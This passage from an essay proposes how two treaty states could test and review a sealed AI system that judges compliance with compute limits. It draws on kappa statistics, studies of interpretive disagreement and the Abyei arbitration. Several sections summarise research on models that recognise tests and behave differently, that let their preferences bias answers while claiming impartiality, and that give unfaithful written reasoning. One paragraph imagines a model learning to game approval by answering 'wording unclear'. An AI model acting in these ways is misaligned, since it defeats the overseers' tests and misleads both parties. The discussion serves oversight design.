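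A model could acquire something like a stake in several ways. An instruction could assign it a side, as in the 2025 test of opinions about countries, where some prompts gave the model the role of a "Chinese patriot". It could read in the record that a "yes" leads to sanctions. Or A and B could give it a stake by training it on invented cases and rewarding it when both delegations approve of the answer. It might then learn to answer "wording unclear" whenever the logs look bad for either side, since that answer offends neither. A and B should reward it only for matching answers that they set beforehand.

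A model with no stake in the outcome can still be swayed by one-sided argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this by giving a model acting as judge the facts of a case, a summary of the legal issue and one side's argument. A and B could use the same design to compare candidate models. A model that changes its verdict on the same facts after reading a page from A is a poor choice, unless the page contains an argument that would also persuade a neutral lawyer.

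Choosing the developer may be the most awkward part, because the companies that build the most capable models are also the ones whose training runs the treaty limits. If A's leading company supplies the model, the sealed system may end up reading its own maker's logs, and possibly the records of its own training. B could object simply because nobody has tested whether the model would protect its maker. A model from a company outside both states would avoid this conflict of interest but would probably read less well. An open model that both states can study in their own laboratories is a reasonable compromise, provided that neither of them trained it.

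## Testing the reading before the system is sealed

A and B now have a question, a list of permitted answers, a record and a candidate model. They can test these together on invented cases while A's logs stay locked away. Mistakes do little harm at this stage, because nobody's compliance is being judged and the model can explain its answers at length. No two states have published a test of this kind, so the procedure is a proposal that draws on methods researchers use for other tasks.

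### A joint test set

1. Each delegation writes 100 invented cases. Each case consists of a set of logs and notes from an inspected party called "State 1".
2. Each delegation answers all 200 cases on its own, with "breach" or "no breach". It hands over a hash of its answers before either side reveals them, so neither can adjust its answers to the other's.
3. The model answers the same cases, using the exact question, instructions and record it would have in a real session.
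4. The delegations compare the three sets of answers. Disagreements go back to the people who drafted the question.
5. After any change of wording, the delegations write new cases and start again.

If the delegations discussed the cases first, they would probably settle their differences politely and never learn how much they had disagreed at the start. They need new cases after each change in wording because the drafters will have fitted the new wording to the old cases.

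The test cases must also distinguish between the possible readings. A single job of 3 × 10²⁶ operations breaks the limit on every reading, so a correct answer shows only that the model can compare two numbers. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are more useful. For example, A's engineers delete an abandoned attempt in one case and reuse its parameters in the other. If the model's answers differ, the reuse is the likely reason.

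The test cases a party writes can reveal its secrets. If A's cases often include about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for synthetic data, B may guess why, so a program should choose the figures at random. A model could also write the cases, but it may have the same blind spots as the model that reads them. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises a similar worry about Anthropic's tests, in which the evaluators were mostly from the same model family as the model being tested.

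### What each disagreement means

If the delegations disagree about a case, they should first rule out simple slips, for instance by each answering some of the cases twice. If A's lawyers match their own earlier answers only 90% of the time, A and B are unlikely to match each other more often. If the disagreement isn't a slip, the delegations have no shared intent about that case, and trying other models won't help until the drafters change the wording.

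If the delegations agree and the model gives a different answer, it has probably misread the question. But the parties should check its reasons before changing anything, because it may be right about the text. For example, both delegations might count reinforcement learning simply because engineers in both countries do, without noticing that their definition leaves it out. In that case they share a special meaning and should write it down. If the model did misread the question, adding a worked example to its instructions may fix the problem, or the parties may need another model.

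A result is hardest to diagnose when the delegations disagree and the model agrees with one of them. The model may favour one state, or the wording may have two reasonable readings and the model prefers one. Swapping the states' names will expose a bias towards a named state, but not a habit of reading "training run" the way B's commentators do. To detect that habit, the testers can replace the term with an invented word that has the same full definition and see whether the answers change. If neither test changes the answers, ambiguous wording is the more likely explanation, and the model should have answered "wording unclear".

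### An example with 200 cases

Suppose A and B test the second version of their question, which lists what to count but says nothing about divided runs or about teachers in distillation. Their answers come out like this:

| | B: breach | B: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: breach | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A: no breach | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 cases, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A answers "breach" half the time and B 45% of the time, so two delegations answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55, or 50%, of the cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

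κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when one answer is much more common than the other. If both delegations had answered "breach" in only 5 cases and "no breach" in 165, with the same 30 disagreements, they would still agree 85% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.17.

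Kappa does not correct for easy cases. If A and B added 200 obvious cases, half of them breaches, and agreed on all of them, agreement would rise to 92.5% and kappa to 0.85, although nobody had improved the wording. A delegation that wants to declare the question finished can therefore get a high score by writing easy cases, so the parties should not make signing depend on reaching a certain kappa. They will learn more by reading the 30 disagreements.

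Suppose all 20 cases in which only A finds a breach involve distillation, because A counts the teacher's training and B doesn't. Suppose also that in the 10 cases in which only B finds a breach, someone has split a training run, and B adds the parts together. The 30 disagreements then come from two disputes, which the drafters can settle in two sentences.

Suppose that the model matches the delegations on 164 of the 170 agreed cases. In the other six, it misreads the question by leaving out discarded samples of synthetic data, which the question expressly counts. On the disputed cases, the model sides with B 26 times out of 30, and A complains of bias. The 30 cases are not independent, because they all arise from two disputes. A model that settled each dispute by tossing a coin would side with B on both a quarter of the time, whereas so lopsided a split would be very unlikely to arise by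 chance across 30 independent cases.

A still has a reason to object, because the model used a different method in each dispute and both choices helped B. It read the list literally when it left out the teacher, which the list doesn't mention, but it relied on the limit's purpose when it joined the divided runs. The delegations should ask it to apply one method to both disputes, as an impartial system would have had to do with the American laser and the Soviet radar.

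### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the drafters fix the wording and the model then misreads none of 100 new cases. If its true rate of misreading were p, the chance of seeing no misreading in n cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

| New cases, with no misreading | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
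| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A single misreading in 100 cases would raise the bound to about 4.7%. Testing more cases would tighten the bounds, and the model can answer thousands in a day. But the delegations have to answer them too, and 3,000 cases would keep their lawyers busy for months.

The bounds apply only if the real case is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones. Real disputes are not, because states seldom argue about clear cases. Disputes cluster at the edges of a definition, where a model is most likely to go wrong. The inspected party, A, also chooses which jobs it runs. A misreading rate of 1% could mean that the model occasionally misreads every kind of job, or that it misreads one kind every time. If the latter, A needs to find only that kind. A can search for it on its own copy of the model, and will then leave it out of the test set.

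B has a motive to find and report such edges, because it fears that A will use them. But the treaty limits B as well, so B may prefer to keep quiet about an edge that it could use itself. The parties can rely less on each other's candour if a program builds test cases systematically. Eight yes-or-no facts about a job, such as whether it changed parameters or started from a foreign model, give 256 combinations, and the parties can test them all. These tests would still miss a technique that only A's engineers know about.

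### The Princeton experiments on ambiguous rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Princeton, ran the closest experiment to this procedure in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They studied the written principles that developers use to train chatbots, asking models whether real chatbot responses complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles. Their test scenarios were 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and chatbots.

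They measured disagreement as entropy. If p(y) is the share of readers who give answer y, the entropy is

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

With five readers and a yes-or-no answer, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The first experiment used five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios, and for a rule requiring a response to recognise a right to equality, at least one dissented in 94%. He and colleagues then chose the five rules with the most disagreement and told every model to use the same interpretive strategy. They tried twelve strategies, most adapted from the canons in *Reading Law*, a treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 scenarios.

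| What the rule requires of a response | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (follow the purpose) | 0.55 (a list excludes what it omits) |
| Recognition of equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (a list excludes what it omits) | 0.79 (keep strictly to the words) |
| Caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (read the parts as compatible) | 0.57 (a term keeps one meaning) |
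| A desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (every word adds something) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| A preference for human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (a list excludes what it omits) | 0.67 (add nothing to the text) |

An interpretive rule usually helped, but the best one for one text was among the worst for another. For the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve strategies created more disagreement where the models had agreed than they removed where the models had disagreed, on a measure that weighs the two effects separately. A and B should therefore test their interpretive rule on their own question rather than rely on its reputation among lawyers. None of the twelve strategies corresponds to Article 31, which combines several of them.

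Without instructions on how to interpret a rule, all five models also tended to follow its purpose when that gave the opposite answer to a strict reading of the words. The tendency varied with the rule, and on some rules most of the models favored the strict reading. These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so a current one may lean differently, but A and B should expect it to favor one reading even without instructions.

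In the second experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules themselves. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, stood in for twelve interpreters by judging each scenario twelve times, once under each strategy. A smaller model rewrote five rules on which the interpreters had disagreed most. In one method, the researchers showed the smaller model three hard scenarios, asked for ten revisions and kept the one that produced the least disagreement, and they repeated this for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based 80% on agreement and 20% on staying close to the original wording.

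They kept the 5,000 test scenarios out of all this, and disagreement on them still fell sharply for the revisions they selected:

| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
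| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The same model judged the drafts and the final results, so the improvement might be smaller for other kinds of readers. An incidental finding was that three or four of the twelve strategies captured most of the disagreement. The pairs that differed most often were drawn from strict wording, purpose and the rule that a list excludes what it omits, so A and B could save some work by using only those three for a quick test of a draft.

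### Consistency and fidelity

A more consistent reading is not necessarily a more faithful one. One original rule required responses to oppose torture. A soup recipe doesn't do that, so a strict reader would find that it breaks the rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. The revised rule forbids condoning torture, so both readers pass the recipe, but responses no longer have a duty to speak out. (He and colleagues' discussion describes the change the other way round, but the rules they print show a duty becoming a prohibition.) Almost every response obeys a prohibition like this, so it will produce very little disagreement, whatever its author wanted. Three of the five revisions make this kind of change.

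He and colleagues tested for this danger by asking seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. A majority saw no substantial change in each of the five revisions from the reinforcement learning method trained on all the rules together, but said the same of only one of the prompting method's five. The prompting method turned a duty to minimise long-term risks into a duty to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters will seldom disagree about whether a response meets that rule, but it no longer requires what the original did. He and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended.

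A and B could make the same mistake with a sentence that sounds sensible. If they defined a training run as "any job labelled pre-training", every model would count 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations in A's logs and answer no. Entropy would be zero, but A could avoid the limit by relabelling its jobs.

Inconsistency is still informative, because if five models split three to two on a case with one right answer, at least two of them are wrong. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum error rate, but models that all agree can still all be wrong. To measure fidelity, A and B need right answers, and they already have some in the cases on which both delegations agreed. They can require every revision to leave those answers unchanged, unless both delegations decide to change one. The song would have failed this check at once. The check is stronger than asking people whether two sentences mean roughly the same,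 because a delegation may miss a shift in a sentence's meaning but notice when its own answer to a case is reversed.

### Panels of several models

A and B could also have several models read the question and vote. Voting helps less when the models make the same errors, and recent measurements suggest that the best models often do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three models came from different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula for averaging models in the previous section, they were worth only about 1.4 independent models. On a second set of questions, about safety, a majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the three models individually averaged 71%. Adding weaker open models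 made the errors more varied, but on the first set the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models.

Choosing between responses is not much like reading a treaty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a closer task, in which nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people for each item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, so their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, those verdicts would almost always have been right.

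Kohli's models are older than those in the other study. His standard is also debatable for this purpose, because when people split 55 to 45, a model that sides with the minority has not clearly made an error. Shared errors also don't always make a panel useless. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products sold online, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any of its members.

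A and B can still use disagreement within a panel to find unclear wording, but they should not treat agreement among three leading models as three independent confirmations. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors the models share and to choose the voting method. The cases that both delegations answered the same way could serve as that set.

### When a majority contradicts itself

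Voting creates another problem if a breach requires several elements. Suppose three models must decide whether A is responsible for a job and whether the job belongs to the training run. The other elements are undisputed, and A is over the limit only if both answers are yes.

| | A is responsible | The job belongs to the run | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
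| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the models accept each element of a breach, yet a majority find no breach, even though no model has made a mistake in logic. The system's answer depends on whether it counts votes on the elements or on the verdict.

Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986 and gives the example of a court that must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes their admission that "we have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

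The same paper points out that when a breach requires both elements, if a majority finds a breach on the verdict, there must also be a majority for each element. Voting on the elements can therefore add findings of breach but never remove them, which suits B. The effect can reverse when either of two disputed log entries is enough to put A over the limit. Suppose all three models count A's pre-training and reinforcement learning, a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations. One also counts the synthetic data, another also counts the abandoned attempt, and the third counts neither. The first two get totals of 1.15 × 10²⁶ and 1.05 × 10²⁶, so a vote on the verdict finds a breach by two to one. In a vote on each log entry, both disputed entries lose by two to one and A is found to comply, so voting on the elements suits A.

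Nobody can therefore say in general which method favours which state. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. If three models each decided two required elements by tossing coins, the problem would occur in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes, or about 9% of the time. It is rarer when models share their errors, because they vote alike more often. A and B could have the environment count the votes both ways and release "wording unclear" if the results differ and the models disagree about meaning. If they prefer a definite answer, they must choose one method before the logs go in.

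### Models that recognise a test

The joint test assumes that the model will read A's real logs the same way it read the invented ones. That assumption may fail if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models scored the test as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results don't show how often a model considers it unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently.

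The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews it. In some experiments, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. A 2026 experiment with open reasoning models found at most small effects on their answers. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had limited effects on other tests.

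A and B also cannot rely on the model to say that it suspects a test. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always say so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the test. After releasing its flagship model in September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

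Most of this research concerns harmful or deceptive behaviour, and a model has less reason to change how it reads a definition, but it might do so if the real case affected something it favours. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that a model's preferences can shift its answers even when the user asks for accuracy. They asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that the user would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most of the models moved their estimates towards the side that would lead to the donation, and several claimed to be unbiased while doing so. An invented dispute about "State 1" may not reveal such a shift, because nothing depends on the answer.

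Betley and colleagues ran the same question many times and changed only the consequence. This method would suit A and B well because it does not need the model to admit anything. The delegations could give the model identical logs and vary whether the record describes a "yes" as leading to sanctions, a routine meeting or nothing. If its answers change, something other than the question's wording is influencing them. Telling the model to be fair may not fix this. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, where coding agents graded responses, such an instruction removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

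The delegations can also make the tests harder for the model to recognise. A few tidy lines of invented logs don't resemble a real laboratory's records, so the test cases need the same length, format and disorder as real ones. Only A knows what its records look like, and it may not want to supply convincing imitations. A program inside the sealed environment could instead copy A's real logs and alter facts whose effect on the answer both delegations have already agreed on. The model would read the real logs and the altered copies in random order, and the environment would release the real answer only if the model had judged the copies correctly. Changing what a job was for is harder than changing a figure, because the engineers' notes must be rewritten as well, and a clumsy edit could show the model which version was real.

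If the model is open, both states can examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of six models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones. Other researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did in real use. A and B could use the same technique to check whether the answers on their joint test set depend on the model treating the questions as a test. A should want this check as much as B, since a model that interprets the question leniently in a test may interpret it strictly when the logs are real.

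## Handling a disputed answer when the reasoning stays secret

Suppose A and B finish their tests, load A's real logs and get the answer "no". They had agreed that the system would answer "no" only if A stayed below the limit on every reasonable reading of "training run". B doubts the answer. To judge whether the system read the question faithfully, B needs to know which readings it accepted and how it applied them to A's jobs. But a reason such as "A stays below the limit because generated data does not count" would reveal that A generated a lot of data, which is the kind of secret the sealed system is meant to protect.

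State A knows its own totals, so it can tell if the system wrongly rejected a reading that puts it over the limit. Only A can notice this error, and A gains from it. If the system wrongly answers "yes", A will notice and want to complain, but it can't prove its case without revealing its logs.

### Why some checks must reveal the secret

B wants something like a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this is not possible in general when the answer depends on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, even if the checker can spend far longer than the original computation took.

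A simplified version of their argument uses a table in which each row is a possible drug molecule and each column is a laboratory test. A company claims that one molecule passes every test but will not say which. A customer can see a result only by asking the laboratory about a particular molecule. A lying company could pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as it would if that molecule had passed every test. Its messages would look just like an honest company's, so the customer could expose the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule. A check that reliably catches liars must therefore lead the customer to the chosen molecule, which means it will also reveal an honest company's molecule.

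B is in the customer's position if outside experts decide what counts as training. To confirm their judgement about one of A's jobs, B would have to describe the job to them. The theorem suggests that better cryptography alone may not remove this dilemma. It does not show that every treaty check leaks, because it concerns a specially constructed problem with random test results, and experts' judgements are not random. Chiesa and colleagues also show that having two AI systems debate in front of a judge does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the honest one knows it, the impossibility proof still applies.

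They get around the problem by having the outside source sign each answer cryptographically. A could then prove to B that it holds a genuine signed judgement supporting its claim, without showing B the job. The signer still sees the job, and B has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers. An enclave could sign a model's answers in the same way, but the signature would prove only what the model answered.

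### Five ways to review an answer

The parties can publish the reading without publishing the facts. A reading should depend on the treaty and the record, so the system can produce it before receiving A's logs, and publishing it then reveals nothing about A. The environment would run the model twice, first to list the reasonable readings and then to apply them to the logs. A would hand over a hash of its logs before the first run so that it could not relabel jobs to suit the published list. B would see if the list left out the readings that count synthetic data.

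Some ambiguities appear only once the system sees the facts. If the system then publishes the reading "an attempt does not count once the developer has deleted the model", B may guess that A deleted a model. The second run should therefore answer "wording unclear" whenever it needs a reading that is not on the list. Publishing readings makes systematic bias easier to see but does not correct it.

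If B objects to a reading, the parties can redefine the disputed term and ask the system again. A full definition leaves little room for bias in how the system interprets that term, but B gets a second answer about the same logs, which can reveal as much as any other follow-up question. B could dispute definitions just to compare the answers, so both states should have to sign the new definition, and each repeat should count towards the limit on questions. It would be unfair to treat A as a violator under a definition that did not exist when it planned its jobs. A "yes" to the repeated question could instead oblige A to declare the run.

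A second sealed system could read the logs and the first system's reasoning, then release only "reasonable" or "not reasonable", which reveals at most one bit. This check is less useful the more often the two systems make the same errors. Suppose the first system misreads 5% of cases, and the second detects none of the misreadings it would make itself and 80% of the rest. If the systems share no errors, 1% of all answers are undetected misreadings. If the second would make half of the first's errors, 3% are. Whoever supplies the second system could build it to reject answers that hurt their side, so it needs the same testing as the first.

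A few cleared human reviewers could read everything at A's own facility and report only whether the answer stands. They are the most likely to notice a leaning that all the leading models share, but they are also the greatest risk to A, because nobody can erase their memories. Letting B appoint them would in effect give B access to A's secrets, yet B will not believe reviewers appointed by A. Reviewers from third states would ease both problems, but people who understand frontier training well have often worked for a company in A or B.

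Finally, the parties could separate the question of meaning from the facts and send it to arbitrators. *Treaty-Following AI* considers giving treaties for AI agents their own arbitral or adjudicatory bodies. A and B might ask one, "Does generated data count if the developer discards it?" The arbitrators could hear both states, publish their reasons and bind the system in later sessions. The question itself may reveal something, since it suggests that discarded data matters to the case. To limit this, the system could choose the question from a prepared list, and the environment could mix it with others chosen at random, though the arbitrators would then have to answer unnecessary questions.

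| Option | What it can reveal | Who can abuse it | Can it correct a systematic leaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the reading | Nothing, if the system fixes it before seeing the logs | A, by planning later jobs around it | No, but it makes the leaning visible |
| Run again with a new definition | A second answer about the same logs | B, by collecting comparisons | Yes, for that term |
| Second sealed system | At most one bit | Whoever supplies the second model | Only if the two models do not share it |
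| Cleared human reviewers | Everything, to a few people | The reviewers and whoever appoints them | Yes, if they are impartial |
| Arbitrators who rule on meaning alone | A hint, through the choice of question | Whoever words the question or wants delay | Yes, for the terms they rule on |

A and B should start with the options that reveal least. If the system publishes its readings of the question and the arbitrators settle any objections before it receives the logs, most disputes about meaning will be resolved before it answers. The parties may still disagree about whether the system applied those readings correctly to the facts. Only a second system or human reviewers can check that without giving B another answer about A's logs.

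### The Abyei arbitration

An arbitration over land in Sudan shows how reviewers handle both kinds of error. In 2005 Sudan's government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), a southern rebel movement, signed a peace agreement. It ended what *The Abyei Award*, a law article, calls the longest civil war in Africa. The residents of Abyei, an oil-rich district between north and south, were to vote on whether to join the south, which might leave Sudan. The agreement defined their territory as "the area of the nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms transferred to Kordofan in 1905".

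The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2009) explains the two readings of that phrase. The government's territorial reading took "transferred" to describe "area", meaning that in 1905 the British and Egyptian administration had moved a piece of land, bounded to the north by the Bahr el Arab river, from one province to another. The SPLM/A's tribal reading took "transferred" to describe "chiefdoms", meaning that the administration had moved a people, and the area was wherever the nine chiefdoms lived in 1905, including land well north of the river. The Arabic text had the same ambiguity.

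The United Kingdom, the United States and a regional organisation in the Horn of Africa nominated five experts to draw the boundaries. The experts considered the government's evidence persuasive at first, but then found that officials in 1905 had confused the Bahr el Arab with another watercourse. They adopted the tribal reading. In July 2005 they reported that the Ngok Dinka had settled permanently as far north as latitude 10°10′ and had shared the land between there and 10°35′ with Misseriya nomads. They put the boundary halfway between the two lines, at 10°22′30″.

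The report was supposed to be final and binding, but the government refused to accept it, according to the Enough Project, an advocacy group. The two sides agreed to arbitration in July 2008, after violence that included the burning of Abyei town, according to ASIL's *Abyei Arbitration*. Like Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, they agreed on a conditional task. Five arbitrators would decide whether the experts had exceeded their mandate and, if so, draw the boundaries themselves.

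That instruction did not specify how strictly to judge the experts' reading. The government argued that the reading had to be correct, while the SPLM/A wanted the arbitrators to presume it was correct and reject it only in an exceptional case. The arbitrators found the wording ambiguous, even though it came from an agreement meant to resolve an earlier ambiguity.

The arbitrators decided that the experts' reading only had to be reasonable. They reasoned that if they chose the correct reading themselves at the first stage, that stage would no longer be distinct from the second. The parties had also picked the experts for their knowledge of history and geography, and presumably wanted their judgement rather than that of lawyers. The International Court of Justice's judgment in the Guinea-Bissau case supported the same approach.

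The tribal reading passed this test. The grammar supported both readings, but the vote was mainly meant to benefit the Ngok Dinka, and a boundary along the river could have split them. The arbitrators accepted that the territorial reading was also reasonable, and they disagreed on which was better. One of them, Gerhard Hafner, thought the territorial reading was more correct but accepted that this did not affect the result. Another, Awn Al-Khasawneh, wrote a dissent.

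The experts did less well on the boundary lines. The arbitrators held that the experts had a duty to give reasons. They inferred this duty from the instruction to rely on "scientific analysis and research", the decision's importance to the people who lived there, the fact that both sides had argued their case, and the absence of any appeal. The standard was low, in that the reasons could be unpersuasive or even wrong as long as a reader could follow how the experts had reached each conclusion. The arbitrators would set a conclusion aside if it had no reasons, or if the reasons were incoherent, obviously contradictory or frivolous.

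| Boundary | The experts' line | Their reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, permanent settlement | 10°10′N | Evidence of settlement and land use | Kept |
| North, with half of the shared land | 10°22′30″N | The shared land ended roughly where a sandy belt did | Set aside |
| South | Provincial boundary of 1956 | Neither side disputed it | Kept |
| East | 29°32′15″E | The SPLM/A claimed nothing farther east, and a sketch map that the experts called inconclusive | Set aside |
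| West | Provincial boundary of 1956 | None | Set aside |

The northern boundary therefore moved about 23 kilometres south, to 10°10′. The arbitrators kept the tribal reading when they drew new eastern and western lines, relying mainly on a 1951 article by Paul Howell, a British district commissioner and anthropologist. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Abyei Arbitration* (2009), a press release that the arbitrators approved, the new eastern line was at 29°00′ and the western one at 27°50′.

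### What an answer without reasons would face

A one-word answer would fail the Abyei test because, like the western boundary, it would lack adequate reasons. But the Permanent Court of Arbitration's award recognises that parties may explicitly consent to a decision without reasons. A and B should write that consent into their treaty, or the losing state can argue that the answer is void.

Consent from A and B would remove the legal objection to secret reasoning, but a reviewer would still have trouble checking the answer. The Abyei arbitrators described reasons as "the principal way" for a reviewer to establish whether a decision is reasonable. If A and B publish only the system's reading of the question, a reviewer can assess that reading, as the arbitrators assessed the experts' tribal reading, but can't assess how the system applied it. Every conclusion that the arbitrators set aside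 had failed because of how the experts applied their reading, so a reviewer who saw only the reading would have upheld the whole report.

The case also supports listing "evidence insufficient" among the permitted answers. Most of the arbitrators thought the experts had to draw a boundary however weak the evidence was, while Hafner thought they could have reported that it was insufficient. A and B can avoid the same disagreement by including that answer in the list.

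Reasonableness may be the wrong standard for reviewing how a sealed system interprets a question. The Abyei experts received deference because the parties had chosen them for what they knew. A and B chose their system largely because it doesn't retain what it reads, and experienced arbitrators would probably interpret a treaty at least as well. The arbitrators should therefore decide questions of meaning themselves, replacing the system's reading with the best one they can find. Reasonableness is better suited to reviewing how the system applied the question to the facts, because otherwise every close judgement about one of A's jobs would have to be made again.

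A review for reasonableness can also miss bias. If a model sided with A in every close case, each answer could be defensible, and a reviewer who considered the cases one at a time would uphold them all. If a fair model is equally likely to favour either state in a close case, it would favour A five times in a row about 3% of the time. Such a run would be suspicious, but the two states might need years to accumulate five close cases.

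### Whether written reasoning shows how a model decided

A second system or a human reviewer would probably begin with the model's written reasoning, the text many models produce before answering. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers also study monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading that text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are out of date, but several models also wrongly claimed to be unbiased in the 2026 donation test by Betley and colleagues.

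OpenAI's September 2026 caution about relying on GPT-6 Astra's test results also applies to explanations. A model's explanations may be accurate throughout the joint test but less accurate on A's real logs.

Written reasoning may be more informative on hard tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model has to use the text as working memory when a task needs many steps, although further training could make the text less revealing. Sorting hundreds of jobs and adding up their operations is such a task. But a model could favour one reading of "training run" without writing any steps, and then produce an argument for it. The reasoning may therefore be least reliable on the meaning of "training run", which is the point A and B are most likely to dispute.

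Reviewers can test a stated reason by removing what it relies on. If the model writes that generated data does not count because of a joint statement, the environment can rerun the model without that statement. If the answer stays the same, either the statement was not the real reason or the model had another sufficient reason. The environment can repeat this for every reason and release only the overall result.

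A model's stated reasons can have some use even when they don't reflect how it reached its answer. The Abyei arbitrators checked whether the experts' written reasons supported the lines on the map, without investigating what had motivated the experts. They could spot a contradiction without knowing its cause. Reviewers can check a model's argument in the same way, but they won't catch a biased model that produces good arguments.

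### Precedent without memory

A sealed system cannot follow its earlier rulings, as courts usually try to, because the environment erases each session. It could exclude synthetic data when inspecting A in March but count it when inspecting B in September. Using the same model and record makes such inconsistency less likely, but different logs may still lead to different readings.

Consistency therefore has to come from a published list of agreed readings that the parties update and load into every session. An entry might look like this:

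> Operations used to generate data count towards a training run, even if the developer discards some of the samples. If a developer spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations generating data and trains on a tenth of it, all 2 × 10²⁵ operations count. This rule applies to runs that begin after 1 March 2027.

Testers can use the example as a case with a known answer, and the date protects a state that planned its jobs under an earlier reading. Once both states sign the entry, it also counts as a later agreement about the treaty's meaning, which the system would have to consider anyway.

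Entries can come from the joint commission, from arbitrators or from test cases on which both delegations agree. The system's own answers should not become entries automatically. A "no" doesn't show which reading produced it, and if a published reading went straight onto the list, one misreading would bind every later session. The Abyei arbitrators could take their standard of review from an 18-year-old judgment because the judges had explained it, which a series of one-word answers would not have done.

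A state that benefits from unclear wording may refuse to sign an entry that would clarify it. A and B could agree in advance that an arbitral ruling goes onto the list at once and stays there until both states vote to remove it. This would give the arbitrators considerable power, since the winner of each ruling would have little reason to vote to remove it.

### Finality and correction

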